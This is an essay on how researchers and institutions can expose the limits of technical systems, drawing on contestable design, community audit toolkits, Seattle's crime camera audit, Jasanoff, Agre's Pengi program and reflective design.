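Senior researchers often advise junior ones to reduce a paper's "attack surface", meaning anything a reviewer could criticize. The term comes from computer security, where it refers to all the points where an intruder might get in. Widder and Le Goues instead want authors to state their judgement calls in the methods section, including the reasonable alternatives and why they rejected them, and to explain how each choice limits their claims. They want reviewers to ask authors to expose these "cracks" and to stop treating them as defects.

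The makers of a bug-finding tool might count a finding as genuine if the project's maintainers accept it. They could explain that they chose this measure because it takes little effort and is public, that they could have asked users instead, and that maintainers may accept reports more readily from well-known laboratories. A reader who cares about disabled users would then know what to study next. Researchers who fear rejection are unlikely to write this way on their own, so reviewers probably have to change first.

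Widder and Le Goues borrow the term contestable design for systems that stay open to challenge. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement As Policy*, define it as design that "exposes value-laden features and parameters" and keeps people involved as the system develops and comes into use. They were writing about governments that buy machine learning systems the same way they buy office furniture. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* describes one of their examples, a criminal sentencing tool that took gender into account. There was no clear sign that the state had ever deliberated about how the tool should use gender, and the evidence suggested that the vendor had decided. A legislature would have had to debate such a rule in public. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that an agency should treat a purchase as policymaking when the system's design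 contains policy decisions, and should explain its reasons.

At the clinic, somebody has to choose the predicted risk above which staff double-book a slot. A lower cut-off leaves fewer slots empty, but more patients arrive to find their slot double-booked. The supplier of an ordinary product might fix the cut-off at 40% and never mention it. In a contestable product, the screen would show the cut-off and who chose it, staff could change it, and the clinic would review it every few months with patients. Stating a prediction's limits shows people that there is something to argue about, and contestable design also gives them a way to change it, although the clinic still decides whom to invite to the review.

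### Questions for people outside the company

People watched or scored by a system usually have no access to its settings and may not know it exists. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2021) developed tools for them in *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates*. Widder cites these tools as a way to let in other kinds of knowledge. The team worked in Seattle with a Muslim civil rights group, an organization that preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington. It also paid three panels of activists to criticize drafts, and their comments made the toolkit shorter, less technical and more concerned with harm.

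A user starts with a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the technology makes guesses, predictions or suggestions. It ends in "probably" because the team wanted people to keep asking about borderline cases, including some uses of Microsoft Excel. A worksheet then helps the user list separately what the vendor claims about the system, what the government claims, and how somebody could misuse it. A map of the parts of such systems explains the terms.

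The questionnaire is for asking officials and vendors directly, for instance during a public comment period. Some questions concern technical failure, when the system doesn't work as intended:

- Has anyone other than the manufacturer tested its accuracy?
- How will it perform in the place where the city will use it?
- How do its users learn to recognize and correct errors?

Others concern social failure, meaning injustice that can occur even when the system works as intended:

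- How has anyone checked that the data don't reflect practices such as racial profiling?
- Will the agency reuse the data for another purpose?
- What part does the community have in overseeing errors and outcomes?

More testing can answer the technical questions, while the social ones mostly concern limits of the frame.

The partners wanted questions that would be tough for officials but wouldn't "stump" them. The team also dropped a checklist that would have rated each system as a low, medium or high risk, because it wanted communities to reach their own conclusions. The toolkit gives nobody a legal right to a reply, but it suggests that if officials can't answer, the city may not need the technology and could reject it.

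Krafft and colleagues report one trial of the toolkit, a one-hour online meeting in June 2020. Members of a civil rights coalition applied it to software that assesses defendants before trial, a face recognition app and a contact tracing app. They did so easily, most found the questionnaire very useful, and two who were working on state campaigns said it would inform their work. The participants were experienced advocates in a friendly setting, and the trial couldn't show whether officials would give better answers. The team had no money to translate the toolkit, which must limit its use among immigrants. No published study appears to have followed what campaigners did with it afterwards.

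Other organizations have since published similar tools. Eticas Foundation, which has worked on community-led audits for years, says these audits are needed because even experienced organizers often don't know the specifics of AI, and so have trouble describing and challenging its effects. A guide promoted in Women in AI's *Empowering Communities to Audit AI* offers seven methods for auditing systems such as facial recognition and pricing tools, and describes cases in which community-led audits exposed discrimination in Europe. Amnesty International UK's *New Amnesty toolkit arms activists to hold states and tech giants accountable* announces a toolkit for systems in welfare, policing, healthcare and education. A research project described in the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) aims to help people without AI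 expertise report harms they have experienced. More people can therefore carry out an audit than in 2021, but it is harder to find evidence that those who run the systems act on the results.

### Seattle's cameras

Seattle had unusually good conditions for community audits. A 2017 ordinance requires the city to list its surveillance technologies and write an impact report on each one before the council decides whether to approve it. A working group of community representatives gives input on each report.

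In October 2024 the council approved police cameras and software for a "real-time crime center", where staff combine camera feeds with other police data. The Urbanist reported that the council did so over strenuous objections from the city's civil rights office and the working group, most of whose members did not support a pilot. In September 2025 the council voted 7–2 to expand the program to three more areas, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle City Council approves expansion of crime cameras*. The working group received notice of the change, but a City of Seattle report says the ordinance didn't require a second assessment for a "material update". So the community's main formal chance to object came before the expansion.

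Katie Wilson, a new mayor who had campaigned against surveillance, paused the expansion in March 2026 until auditors could examine privacy and data handling (Seattle Mayor's Office, *Mayor Wilson announces next steps on surveillance pilot project*, 2026). She left most existing cameras running but turned off one that overlooked a clinic providing reproductive and gender-affirming care. In October, Sundberg described two other reports in *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (2026). They found that the center was streaming traffic cameras without authorization and that federal agencies had access to traffic camera data.

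The Policing Project at New York University published the mayor's audit on November 9. Outside experts, not residents, carried it out, but it covered several of the subjects in the toolkit's questionnaire. Barnett (2026) reports in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* that the auditors made 19 recommendations. The most ambitious was that police should get a warrant before searching footage to trace someone's past movements. Police also told the auditors that when they tested their object-recognition software, a search for a person in grey trousers and a grey shirt found a pigeon.

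The auditors also looked at how police measured success. By the department's count, the center assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helped close 10 of them. But police counted any action by an analyst as assistance, such as checking a camera, even if it turned up nothing useful, as Barnett (2026) reports in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle*. The department decided what counted as help, much as a developer decides what counts as a bug, and the figures were hard to interpret without its definition. The auditors called the evidence that such surveillance helps solve or prevent crime "thin".

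Wilson approved the expansion the next day. She plans to adopt many of the recommendations, but her announcement left out the warrant requirement. She said police don't use the center to trace people after the fact, although Barnett's report on the audit had described officers doing so. Civil rights groups called the decision a betrayal of her campaign promises, according to Sundberg (2026) in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle*.

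KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2026) notes that the auditors had taken no position on whether the center should continue or expand. They addressed how the city should govern its cameras, and the mayor used their answer in deciding whether to have more of them. The audit will probably bring some protections, such as a limit on how long footage stays on the vendor's servers, but it may also have made the expansion easier to defend. Nobody can tell from one city whether the mayor would have decided differently without the audit.

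### Jasanoff's four questions

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, described the same difficulty in government in *Technologies of Humility* (2003). She gives the name "technologies of hubris" to methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to predict and manage the effects of technology. She thinks these methods produce overconfidence by concentrating on what experts already know. They also shut out people who can't put their objections in the experts' terms, and they seldom change in response to criticism of their assumptions. For instance, scientists kept refining tests for toxic chemicals while still assuming that people are exposed to one chemical at a time.

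She wanted governments to add "technologies of humility", habits of thought and ways of deliberating that start from the limits of prediction. They focus on four matters, each with a question that citizens should help answer. The last column shows how they apply to the Seattle case.

| Focus | Question | What Jasanoff wants people to examine | In Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | What is the purpose? | Whether experts have defined the problem too narrowly or wrongly | The auditors examined how to govern the cameras, not whether to have them |
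| Vulnerability | Who will be hurt? | People's history, place and social ties, as well as their statistical group | Immigrants and people seeking abortions fear that federal agents will obtain footage |
| Distribution | Who benefits? | Who gains and who loses, from early in development | Bereaved families may see more crimes solved, while everyone in view gives up some privacy |
| Learning | How can we know? | Competing explanations of what has happened so far | The police chief partly credited cameras for a month without homicides, but nobody had run a controlled comparison |

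Widder asks people who do technical work to point out its limits. Jasanoff gives more of this job to institutions, which have to create occasions for other people to speak and respond to what they say. Her questions are more specific than a request to acknowledge the limits of quantification, so a council could put them on an agenda. She compared them to pebbles thrown into a pond, "with untested force", and did not claim to have shown that they work.

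### Problems with participation

Jasanoff was already cautious about public participation because people may lack the time or knowledge to take part, may get their chance only after officials have settled the main options, and may find that a risk assessment has no place for their objection. Later critics found similar faults in AI projects that invite the public to take part. Widder cites Sloane and colleagues (2022) for the criticism that such projects fall short when participants have no say in the terms, including what counts as knowledge, and no promise of continued involvement. Seattle's working group had a legal role and a written report, but the council could approve the cameras anyway. Before any consultation, it is useful to ask which decisions it could still change, and the organizers should call it an announcement if there are none.

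Giving participants a veto would solve this problem, but it would also let a small, unelected group block something most residents want. A more modest rule would have required the council to answer each of the working group's objections in public before it voted, and to consult the group again before it expanded the program. These requirements might not have changed the result, but residents could have challenged the council's stated reasons.

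Delgado and colleagues (2023), whom Widder also cites, are concerned with scale. A company can meet twelve wheelchair users for an afternoon and learn about kerb ramps. If it wants to hear from people in 200 cities, it will be tempted to send a survey asking them to rate the robots from one to five, which would record "stranded in a traffic lane" only as a score of one. It could instead hold long conversations in a few places, base its survey on what it hears, and leave space for people elsewhere to report something new. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* recommends that developers and the organizations that use their systems talk directly to the people most affected before release.

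Sloane and colleagues point out that participation is also work, and often unpaid. Krafft and colleagues paid their panels, which is a simple remedy when a project has a budget. But paying panels doesn't help someone who files a bug report or takes an unpaid afternoon off to speak at a council meeting. If the company under scrutiny pays, people may hesitate to criticize it, so money from a public body or a foundation would be better.

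The hardest problem is that the people affected disagree. When Wilson paused the expansion, she said that cameras make some residents feel safer and others less safe, and concluded that the city should base its decision "on more than feelings". She was right that feelings can't establish whether cameras solve crimes. The University of Pennsylvania is evaluating crime, investigations and residents' perceptions of the center, which could settle part of the dispute. But even if the evaluation found that 70% of residents felt safer and that police solved more murders, the city would still have to decide how much fear to impose on the other 30%, some of whom may face deportation if footage reaches federal agents. Jasanoff warns that participation can harden a conflict when people argue only about facts and not values.

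Wilson, too, relied partly on experience. When asked about the thin evidence, she cited conversations with police officers and the center's staff, who told her that the cameras help. Their experience should be considered, and so should that of a resident who now avoids a clinic because of the camera outside. If a mayor accepts one as evidence and treats the other as a feeling, she is judging whose knowledge counts, and she should explain why.

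## Critical technical practice and the use of technical failure

Most of the faults described so far came to light because someone outside the technical work spoke up, such as a wheelchair user stuck in traffic or a receptionist who had heard the complaints. Philip Agre (1997), in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, argues that builders can also learn about their assumptions from the trouble they have getting a system to work. Agre, who took a doctorate in AI at MIT in 1988 and later became a social scientist, uses "critical technical practice" to mean technical work in which people also examine their own assumptions critically. He describes how he tried to reform AI in this way and asks readers to take the story as advice to be humble. He had set out to replace the field's ideas completely, but his own programs turned out to rely on some of them.

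### Plans, dishes and hassles

As a student, Agre learned an approach to AI in which acting meant carrying out a plan. The idea came from a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who defined a plan as any hierarchical process that can control the order of a sequence of operations. They thought a plan was essentially the same as a computer program. On this view, a robot making tea first works out the steps, from filling the kettle to pouring, then carries them out in order.

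The word "plan" meant a particular kind of data structure in a program, but in talk about people it meant anything orderly in what they did. A critic who denied that people live by executing data structures therefore seemed to deny that their behaviour had any order. For years Agre could not find a way around this ambiguity. Every thesis topic he tried led back to solutions already in the literature, and he got no help from philosophy or social science because he read every text as a description of how some mechanism worked.

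So Agre began to fill notebooks with detailed accounts of his own daily activities, such as washing the dishes or taking out the rubbish, and to name the patterns he saw. A "hassle" was a small problem that kept recurring in a routine, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit in the sink. Once he had written out one hassle, he noticed others elsewhere. He said that writing out a whole episode always raised questions he hadn't been looking for, which was his answer to the objection that someone who looks for hassles will find them.

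After a couple of years of this, Agre no longer believed that people get through the day by executing plans. His dissertation, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988), argues that people mostly improvise in familiar surroundings, continually deciding what to do next. They do make plans, but a plan is only one of the things they consult. Lucy Suchman and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, both critics of AI, led him to writers who had described everyday activity closely, including Martin Heidegger. He understood these writers only after he stopped translating their work into mechanisms, but an AI dissertation at MIT also needed a working program.

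### How Pengi chose its actions

The first program, RA, worked in a "blocks world", a simulated table of toy blocks that AI researchers often used for tests. It reasoned about its situation afresh at every moment instead of making a plan and then executing it. This was feasible because one moment is usually much like the last, so the program could record the reasons for its conclusions and reuse those conclusions when the reasons still held.

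David Chapman, a fellow student, wrote the second program, Pengi. Agre and Chapman (1987) introduced it in *Pengi* as a system that engages in complex activity without explicit models of the world. It played a video game called Pengo, in which the player steers a penguin around a board full of ice cubes while bees hunt it. The penguin and the bees can kill each other by kicking ice cubes, and a bee can also kill the penguin by stinging it.

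A conventional program would have given every object a name, such as BEE-34, kept an up-to-date model of the whole board, and used the model to work out a sequence of moves. Pengi represented things by their role in what it was doing, such as "the-bee-I-am-attacking". The same circuits dealt with whichever bee was in that role.

The program had a visual system with six markers, which it used rather like fingers resting on the screen, and about twenty operations, such as moving a marker or checking that the space between two marked objects was empty. The decisions came from several hundred logic gates. Apart from the positions of the markers, Pengi remembered only what it had seen a moment earlier. Agre describes an attack that went roughly like this:

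1. One marker stayed on the penguin for the whole game.
2. A second marker jumped among the moving objects near the penguin. When it landed on a bee that was closer than the current target, a third marker moved to that bee, which became the new target.
3. A fourth marker tried out nearby ice cubes. A cube was a good projectile if, among other things, it was standing still and had a clear path to the bee.
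4. The circuits compared the positions of the penguin, the cube and the bee. If the penguin was not yet behind the cube, they proposed moving it there. If it was, they proposed a kick.
5. Other circuits could object to a proposal, and Pengi acted on it only if no objection stood.
6. A moment later, Pengi went through all of this again.

Pengi's best trick took two kicks and looked very much like a plan, but nothing in the program represented the kicks as a sequence. If no cube was in line with a bee, the penguin kicked one so that it slid up against another cube and stopped in the right place, then went round behind it and kicked it at the bee. It made the second kick because it now detected a cube in line with a bee, and it would have done the same if the cube had got there by accident. If a better target came along between the kicks, it pursued that instead.

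*Situated Activity*, a short teaching page by Spector, gives a simpler example of a penguin that follows two rules. It runs away when something is chasing it, and it kicks through a wall if it runs into one. The penguin will run, kick and run again for as long as the chase lasts, although neither rule mentions repetition.

Pengi won from time to time, and Agre thought it played a little better than he did.

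### The view from above

A few years later, Agre realized that both programs had an overhead view of their worlds, as if from infinitely far away. This had seemed natural because diagrams in AI papers usually showed scenes the same way. The view also suited the old idea of a mind that holds a complete picture of its surroundings.

The blocks in RA's world had their names written on them, and the program used the same names in its reasoning, so it never had to work out which thing a symbol stood for. Pengi had more realistic vision, but it had no body and so no real location in its world. A cook at the stove can forget about the fridge behind her for a while, but Pengi faced the entire board, and any part of it might matter at any moment. The cook also knows where she keeps the salt, whereas the bees moved partly at random, so Pengi had to follow each important object across the screen. Agre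 compared this to the way RA kept track of blocks by their names.

Agre had known some of this when he wrote the dissertation, where he says of Pengi, "Nothing is ever behind it." He also reports that the hardest part of writing the program was dividing the visual operations among all the things it had to watch. At the time he found this "encouraging", because human players also struggle to keep track of the bees. By 1997 he saw the constant tracking as a sign that Pengi had kept an assumption he wanted to escape, though the program had not changed. An engineer can see the same problem as a sign of success or as a symptom of a flaw, depending on what they have learned to ask about it. This makes it difficult to learn from technical failures.

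*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) gives a different list of Pengi's weaknesses: it worked for only one game, didn't improve with practice, and couldn't recognize certain kinds of new situations. These are limits within the frame, and Chapman hoped that a program able to learn new skills might overcome all three. The overhead view is a limit of the frame itself, because Pengi could have learned to play perfectly and still have shown nothing about how a creature with a body, surrounded by its environment, decides what to do.

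### Learning from an impasse

The method that Agre drew from this experience can be set out in five steps:

1. Pick an assumption that seems mistaken and work out what practical trouble it should cause.
2. Look for that trouble in the technical work.
3. Diagnose it as deeply as possible. Some difficulties are superficial, while others are symptoms of a confusion that runs through the field.
4. Reformulate the ideas and methods.
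5. Build again, and expect to get stuck on something more instructive.

If the trouble does not appear at the second step, the assumption may still be wrong, because researchers can unintentionally hide a difficulty, for example in vague wording, a convenient notation or the design of an experiment. If the trouble does appear, Agre would not declare AI refuted. He wanted critics to judge a project by how rigorously its researchers struggle with its difficulties, even when the critics disagree with its view of human beings.

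Planning research shows how the steps work. If the world changes while a robot is carrying out a plan, the robot is likely to end up doing things that no longer make sense. Researchers had noticed this and made the robot check before each step that the right conditions still held. Agre objected that this repair left the original assumption in place, because such checks can reveal that a plan is failing but not that a different plan would now be better. RA and Pengi were his reformulation, and their overhead view was the next impasse. His later work fits the pattern. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill study the conventions that agents maintain in their surroundings as they act. Such conventions, like a cook's habit of putting the salt back in the same place, give agents a kind of help that Pengi never had.

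The team at the invented clinic could use the same method. Suppose its engineers suspect that they were wrong to treat a missed appointment as a fact about the patient. If so, adding information about patients should barely improve predictions for days when the telephone line is overloaded. They add age and travel distance to the model, and its predictions improve for every day except Monday. Because they predicted this, they check the telephone log instead of dismissing Monday's result as noise. They find the failed calls and stop counting the callers as absent. The new model then predicts poorly for deaf patients, who can't use the telephone and so never appear in the log.

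### The demand for a better system

When Agre explained his ideas to other AI researchers, they told him that if his alternative was so good, he should use it to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. He believed in building things, but he thought this demand was wrong.

One reason was that a field needs room for criticism, and much useful criticism will go unpublished if every paper has to present a new working system. Another was that AI researchers switched between science and engineering. They made claims about knowledge, learning and language, as scientists do, but when critics said these claims were mistaken, the researchers often replied that the only fair criticism was a system that performed better. Having to build a system also meant that critics had to express their disagreement in the vocabulary they objected to, which he thought was nearly impossible.

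He gives four reasons why it is so hard to create an alternative:

- People are unaware of many of the assumptions behind their own practices.
- Someone who has a new intuition may not be able to turn it into a new technical method.
- Colleagues can stretch their existing terms to cover a new method and then say that it is nothing new.
- A useful system needs several methods working together. The builder has to borrow most of them, and they may pull the new one back towards the old approach.

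Pengi soon met the third obstacle. People asked whether its network of gates was in fact a plan, and Agre replied that it was "if we used the word 'plan' so broadly as to border on uselessness". Matthew Ginsberg, another AI researcher, then described Pengi as an approximate "universal plan". A universal plan is roughly a rule for what to do in every possible situation, and Ginsberg argued that such plans would be impossibly large. Chapman answered that Pengi involved no plans of any kind.

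Chapman also answered with a program. Ginsberg had suggested that this approach could not handle stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman wrote Blockhead in one day, using 152 gates and a few visual markers to solve a harder version of the problem. It acted correctly in every arrangement of 45 blocks, of which there are about 10<sup>56</sup>. A working system was a good reply because the dispute was about what such systems can do, though it could not have settled whether AI researchers had misdescribed human activity.

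Better performance can also change a field more than Agre's argument suggests. In the 2010s, neural networks displaced much of the older AI largely because they did better on shared benchmarks. But those results didn't show which of the old ideas about people were mistaken, and developers still stretch the meanings of words. When they say that a language model is "reasoning", they may mean that it writes out intermediate steps before answering, or they may mean almost anything that resembles thought.

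### Agre and Widder compared

Widder and Agre both want technical people to recognize the limits of their frame, but they expect them to do it in different ways.

| | Agre | Widder |
|---|---|---|
| Where people find the limit | In the trouble they have while building | By comparing technical work with other knowledge of the same problem |
| Who finds it | A builder who has learned to criticize the field | People with lived experience or other training, to whom the author directs readers |
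| Who hears about it | Mainly other builders | Anyone who reads the paper or attends the talk |
| What should change | The field's ideas and methods | Whose knowledge counts |

Agre's method has a serious limitation because a mistaken frame may cause no technical trouble. An engineer could have spent a long time studying the delivery robots that blocked kerb ramps in Pittsburgh without reaching a technical impasse. This limitation probably matters most for systems that work smoothly for their owners.

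Widder's approach has the opposite weakness. People who live with a system may know that it treats them badly but not which assumption in the software is responsible. Lived experience would not have revealed that RA depended on the names written on its blocks, because finding that out required understanding how the program worked.

Agre also requires the builder to try a different design afterwards, which makes a token acknowledgement less likely. An author can state a limit, as Widder recommends, without changing the method.

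The two approaches are closer than the first row of the table suggests. Agre needed his notebooks and his reading in philosophy to see what was wrong with his programs. In that sense he too compared technical work with other knowledge, although the everyday experience he relied on was mostly his own.

#### Citing other disciplines

Agre had annoyed many colleagues by pressing Heidegger on people who didn't want to hear about him. He came to think that invoking an outside discipline as an authority over technical work is essentially destructive. He thought research of this kind can develop only from the designer's own practical experience, and a philosophy that the designer can't connect with that experience will merely discredit it. This bears directly on Widder's advice to cite marginalized scholars and disciplines.

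The two can be reconciled if authors cite other fields' findings about the problem. An engineer designing a tool for law firms can use Suchman's finding that document coders exercised judgement their managers had overlooked, because it suggests something to check. Haraway's claim that all knowledge is situated may be true, but it is much less useful to the engineer and sounds like a reprimand as an opening remark.

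Agre's advice also has a drawback. If outside knowledge counts only once a builder has connected it with a technical difficulty, people with a complaint have to wait for a sympathetic builder to translate it. Widder objects to this expectation. A wheelchair user shouldn't have to find a conceptual confusion in a robot's navigation software before anyone moves the robot. The advice suits an insider arguing with colleagues about how to build things, but it suits someone reporting harm much less well.

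### What the field kept

Researchers cited the Pengi paper extensively, but Agre doubted that its argument was the only reason. The paper appeared as the US military was becoming interested in autonomous battlefield robots. The military's research agency and the AI community soon agreed on the need for "autonomous agents" and "reactive planning", with little involvement from Agre or Chapman. The phrase "reactive planning" again labeled work like theirs as planning, a term they had wanted to get away from. In 1989, Chapman had complained that people wrongly called Pengi reactive, and he thought that systems combining a conventional planner with a reactive part had the worst features of both.

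So the field adopted the technique without most of the criticism. Agre wondered whether even the criticism had been independent of the field's sponsors. Changes in military thinking might have influenced his work without his noticing, or made his laboratory more tolerant of it, and he concluded that he couldn't know.

Malik and Malik (2021), in *Critical Technical Awakenings*, judge that Agre's call for a critical technical practice "largely languished" over the next two decades. They suggest several possible reasons, including that Agre stopped being active in academia and that his essay never clearly defines the practice. They compare his story with those of two other computer scientists who came to doubt the technical outlook they had started with. Kentaro Toyama oversaw at least ten projects in India that used technology to improve education, and found that it never made up for a lack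 of good teachers. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how little privacy ordinary people had, the cryptographer Phil Rogaway asked how his field could be considered a success.

Colleagues of all three resisted their conclusions. According to Rogaway, most cryptographers felt that Snowden's disclosures had nothing to do with them. Malik and Malik infer that evidence alone does not change people's basic assumptions, and that people also need to reflect on them and meet others who have been through the same thing. This is a problem for Agre's method, because a builder who faces an impasse alone may learn nothing from it. Three published accounts by people who did change can't show why they changed and their colleagues didn't, but Agre's own change of mind about Pengi's tracking problem fits Malik and Malik's explanation.

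Malik and Malik also think that Agre's awakening was incomplete. They say he exchanged one kind of elite knowledge for another, and they find no recognition in his account of what people know from experience. This is a little harsh, since Agre spent two years writing down how he washed the dishes, but his essay describes no attempt to learn what people outside universities knew about AI or its effects. Malik and Malik also warn against giving up technical work after losing faith in it, because insiders can put criticism in terms that colleagues will accept and can help bring other people into decisions. Agre had more or less given up technical work by 1997, when he wrote that the middle way between building and criticism was probably no longer his path.

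### Period predictions and step counts

Interest in the idea has since grown. Researchers in human-computer interaction developed it into reflective design, and Public Data Lab's *pluralising critical technical practices* later announced a special issue of the journal *Convergence* about its use in digital research. *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* (Zhu, Sanches and colleagues, 2025) lists recent uses connected with machine learning, including efforts to recover lost ideas from the field's history and a participatory audit of systems that classify emotions.

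Zhu and colleagues study three products that use machine learning to model people. One is Clue, an app that predicts menstrual cycles. Clue advises people whose cycles vary to consider turning off its predictions, and it recommends excluding irregular cycles from the data to improve the results. Yet irregular cycles are common, and Zhu and colleagues cite a study of 1.6 million cycles from US adults in which 22% of people had them. They conclude that the app treats a regular body as the normal one, and they suggest an alternative that would help users explore what affects their cycles, such as shift work, stress or illness.

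The Clue app shows the difference between stating a system's limits and redesigning the system. It tells users which people may get poor predictions, and one of its notices reads "Your body is not a clock" and explains that variation is normal. These notices are candid, and switching off unreliable predictions is a sensible way to abstain, but someone with irregular cycles still gets little from the feature. Irregular cycles may also be hard to predict with any model, so a new design might have to offer something other than a date.

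The second product, a fitness app, comes closer to what Agre had in mind because one of the researchers had helped to develop it. Some people exercise more when they compare themselves with more active people, and others when they compare themselves with less active people. The app shows each user a mixture of profiles and records the user's steps and motivation. An algorithm tests which kind of comparison works best and gradually shows more profiles of that kind.

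Zhu and colleagues point out that the app learns a preference in one setting and then changes the setting. A woman who felt encouraged by occasionally seeing a user less active than she is may feel differently when nearly everyone she sees is less active. They trace the problem to an assumption that people's preferences exist apart from their surroundings, and they propose modeling the surroundings as a second agent that influences the user.

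An engineer might reply that this is nothing new, because methods already exist for preferences that change over time. Agre would have expected that reply, which is partly right. The developers could test whether the problem is real by giving some users the original mixture again after a month and checking whether they still preferred the same comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues base their alternatives on agential realism, a philosophical theory by Karen Barad, and use terms such as "intra-actions" and "agential cuts". Agre's experience with Heidegger suggests this is risky, because most of the engineers who could build the alternatives will not know these terms. The point about the fitness app can be made without them.

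The researchers present their designs as speculation and have not yet built them, and building was the step from which Agre learned the most. A team that built the new version of Clue would soon find out whether people with irregular cycles want to explore the causes or would rather have a day's warning.

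## Reflective design and reflexive data work

Agre looked for hidden assumptions in the trouble builders have with their systems. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, wanted to find them in products that cause no technical trouble. In *Reflective Design*, Sengers, Boehner and colleagues (2005) proposed that designers become aware of their own unconscious assumptions and build things that help users do the same.

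"Reflective Design" keeps Agre's idea of building something around what a field leaves out, but changes his method in three ways. It calls for users to reflect as well as builders. It says builders need not wait for an impasse, since every design leaves something out. And it treats a question about how people live as just as good a reason to build something as a technical problem.

Sengers and colleagues also drew on participatory design, in which designers and users develop a system together. Scandinavian researchers, for example, worked with a union of graphic workers on a tool for laying out newspapers. The process can reveal conflicts between designers and users, but they point out that values both sides share may go unexamined. Widder's advice to consult people with lived experience has the same weakness, because those people may share some of the engineers' assumptions.

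### A museum guide that visitors could mark

Handheld museum guides usually send information one way, from experts to visitors. Sengers, Boehner and a colleague first tried to change this by letting visitors add comments. Visitors rarely used the feature, and many gave reasons such as "I don't feel like what I have to say is of value." They shared the museum's assumption that the experts are the ones who know about art. A researcher who offers people a platform, as Widder recommends, could get the same response.

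The team then built on the choices visitors already made about what to look at. Each visitor designed a small digital imprint, and the guide left it with every object they looked up. Visitors could now ask who else had visited an object, as well as who had made it. One found an object with only one other imprint and wondered if the person who left it was "a kindred spirit". Visitors could leave a mark without feeling qualified to comment. Agre's method would have given the team no reason to begin, because the existing guides delivered information reasonably well.

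### One click between two people

A second project began with designers who had been in long-distance relationships. Communication products usually become more useful as they carry more information or connect more people. The team wanted to know whether a couple could communicate intimacy with a single bit, the smallest unit of information.

Their Virtual Intimate Object was a small circle in the taskbar of each partner's computer. When one partner clicked on it, the other's circle turned bright red. The colour faded, quickly at first and then slowly, until the circle was transparent again after twelve hours. Another click restarted the process.

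Five couples tried it and filled in a logbook every day. They answered ordinary questions about what they would change and odd ones, such as what sound the circle would make if it could. They rated how intimate, embarrassing and enchanting it was from one to seven, then added two scales of their own. One person chose "driving us apart" and gave it a four. In most surveys a four would mean very little, but this participant expressed a doubt by choosing that scale, then softened it with a middling rating. The logbook also asked what participants would call the researchers, and the answers included "Mysterious Watchers" and "Intimacy Dream Team".

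Server records showed that at least some couples used the circle heavily, so the project succeeded by a purely numerical standard. The researchers learned more from the logbooks, in which users described what using the circle was like and suggested improvements such as sounds and a choice of colours. One participant accused the researchers of creating dependency on computers, and they took this scepticism as a sign that they had encouraged reflection.

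That makes failure hard to recognize, since both enthusiasm and criticism count in the project's favour. The trial also can't separate the circle's effect from the logbook's, which asked people to reflect every day. Sengers and colleagues came to see the logbook as part of the experience. They also acknowledge that a system open to many interpretations has no preset benchmark, and that they were still developing ways to tell when such a design has failed.

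### Principles and strategies

Sengers and colleagues derived six principles from these projects and the earlier traditions. Designers should use reflection to find the limits of their field's habits, and to reconsider their own part in the work. They should help users reflect on their lives, and leave them room to doubt the technology or use it for something else. Reflection should happen during ordinary use, though not through a pop-up window that tells people to stop and think. And designers and users should learn from each other. The strategies are more practical:

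| Strategy | In the two projects |
|---|---|
| Leave room for interpretation | A click on the circle had no fixed message |
| Make people feel entitled to take part | Visitors left a mark by doing something they already did |
| Give people back the information they provide | Visitors saw what other visitors had looked at |
| Invite rich feedback | Couples invented their own rating scales |
| Build things in order to learn | The circle tested whether intimacy needs much information |
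| Turn a field's assumptions round | The team designed for couples, when others designed for individuals or groups |

### Doubt on the page and doubt in use

A reflective design gives people a reason to find a system's limits themselves while they use it, whereas a written statement covers limits its author has already found. At the invented clinic, the written statement was an on-screen notice that some patients recorded as absent had tried to cancel. A reflective version might text every patient whose appointment the software recorded as missed, ask what happened, and show the reply beside the record. A receptionist who opened the file would read replies such as "I rang four times" or "My lift didn't come", and staff could learn of reasons that the developers had not thought of.

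But people can misunderstand a design more easily than a sentence. Sengers and colleagues discuss the Dawn Chorus, a speculative bird feeder that would train wild birds to sing their owner's favourite pop songs. Its designers wanted people to think about human domination of nature. People who miss the irony in such a design may dismiss it as silly, or take it as support for the values its designers were questioning. A written caveat is also easier to copy into a report than one expressed through a design. The clinic's manager might see a monthly count of missed appointments without the patients' replies.

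### Assumptions beside the code

People who analyse data make many choices that never appear on screen. A group in Berlin tried to expose some of them by combining Agre's ideas with "co-laboration", an approach to working across disciplines taken from Jörg Niewöhner. *From critical technical practice to reflexive data science* (Hirsbrunner, Tebbe and Müller-Birn, 2022) describes using friction between disciplines as an occasion for reflection, and adapting software development environments, the programs in which people write and run code, to support that reflection.

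They identify three practices from their own work with machine learning: negotiating what can be compared, shifting attention between contexts, and challenging judgements of similarity and difference. Suppose a programmer at the clinic groups patients' complaints automatically by their wording. The software puts "I couldn't get through on Monday" together with "I couldn't get through the side entrance". A social scientist objects that the second patient uses a wheelchair and was at the clinic on time. Under the Berlin approach, the programmer would fix the grouping and also record the disagreement next to the code that decides which complaints are alike, so that the next person to change it would see why the question matters.

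Hirsbrunner and colleagues turn this into a general method with four parts. A team organizes encounters in which people can challenge one another, sets up a network of devices that anchor reflection, negotiates which concerns matter at the time, and designs for reflection. Their account documents their own collaboration, so it shows how a team can work this way, but not whether such a team makes better decisions than others.

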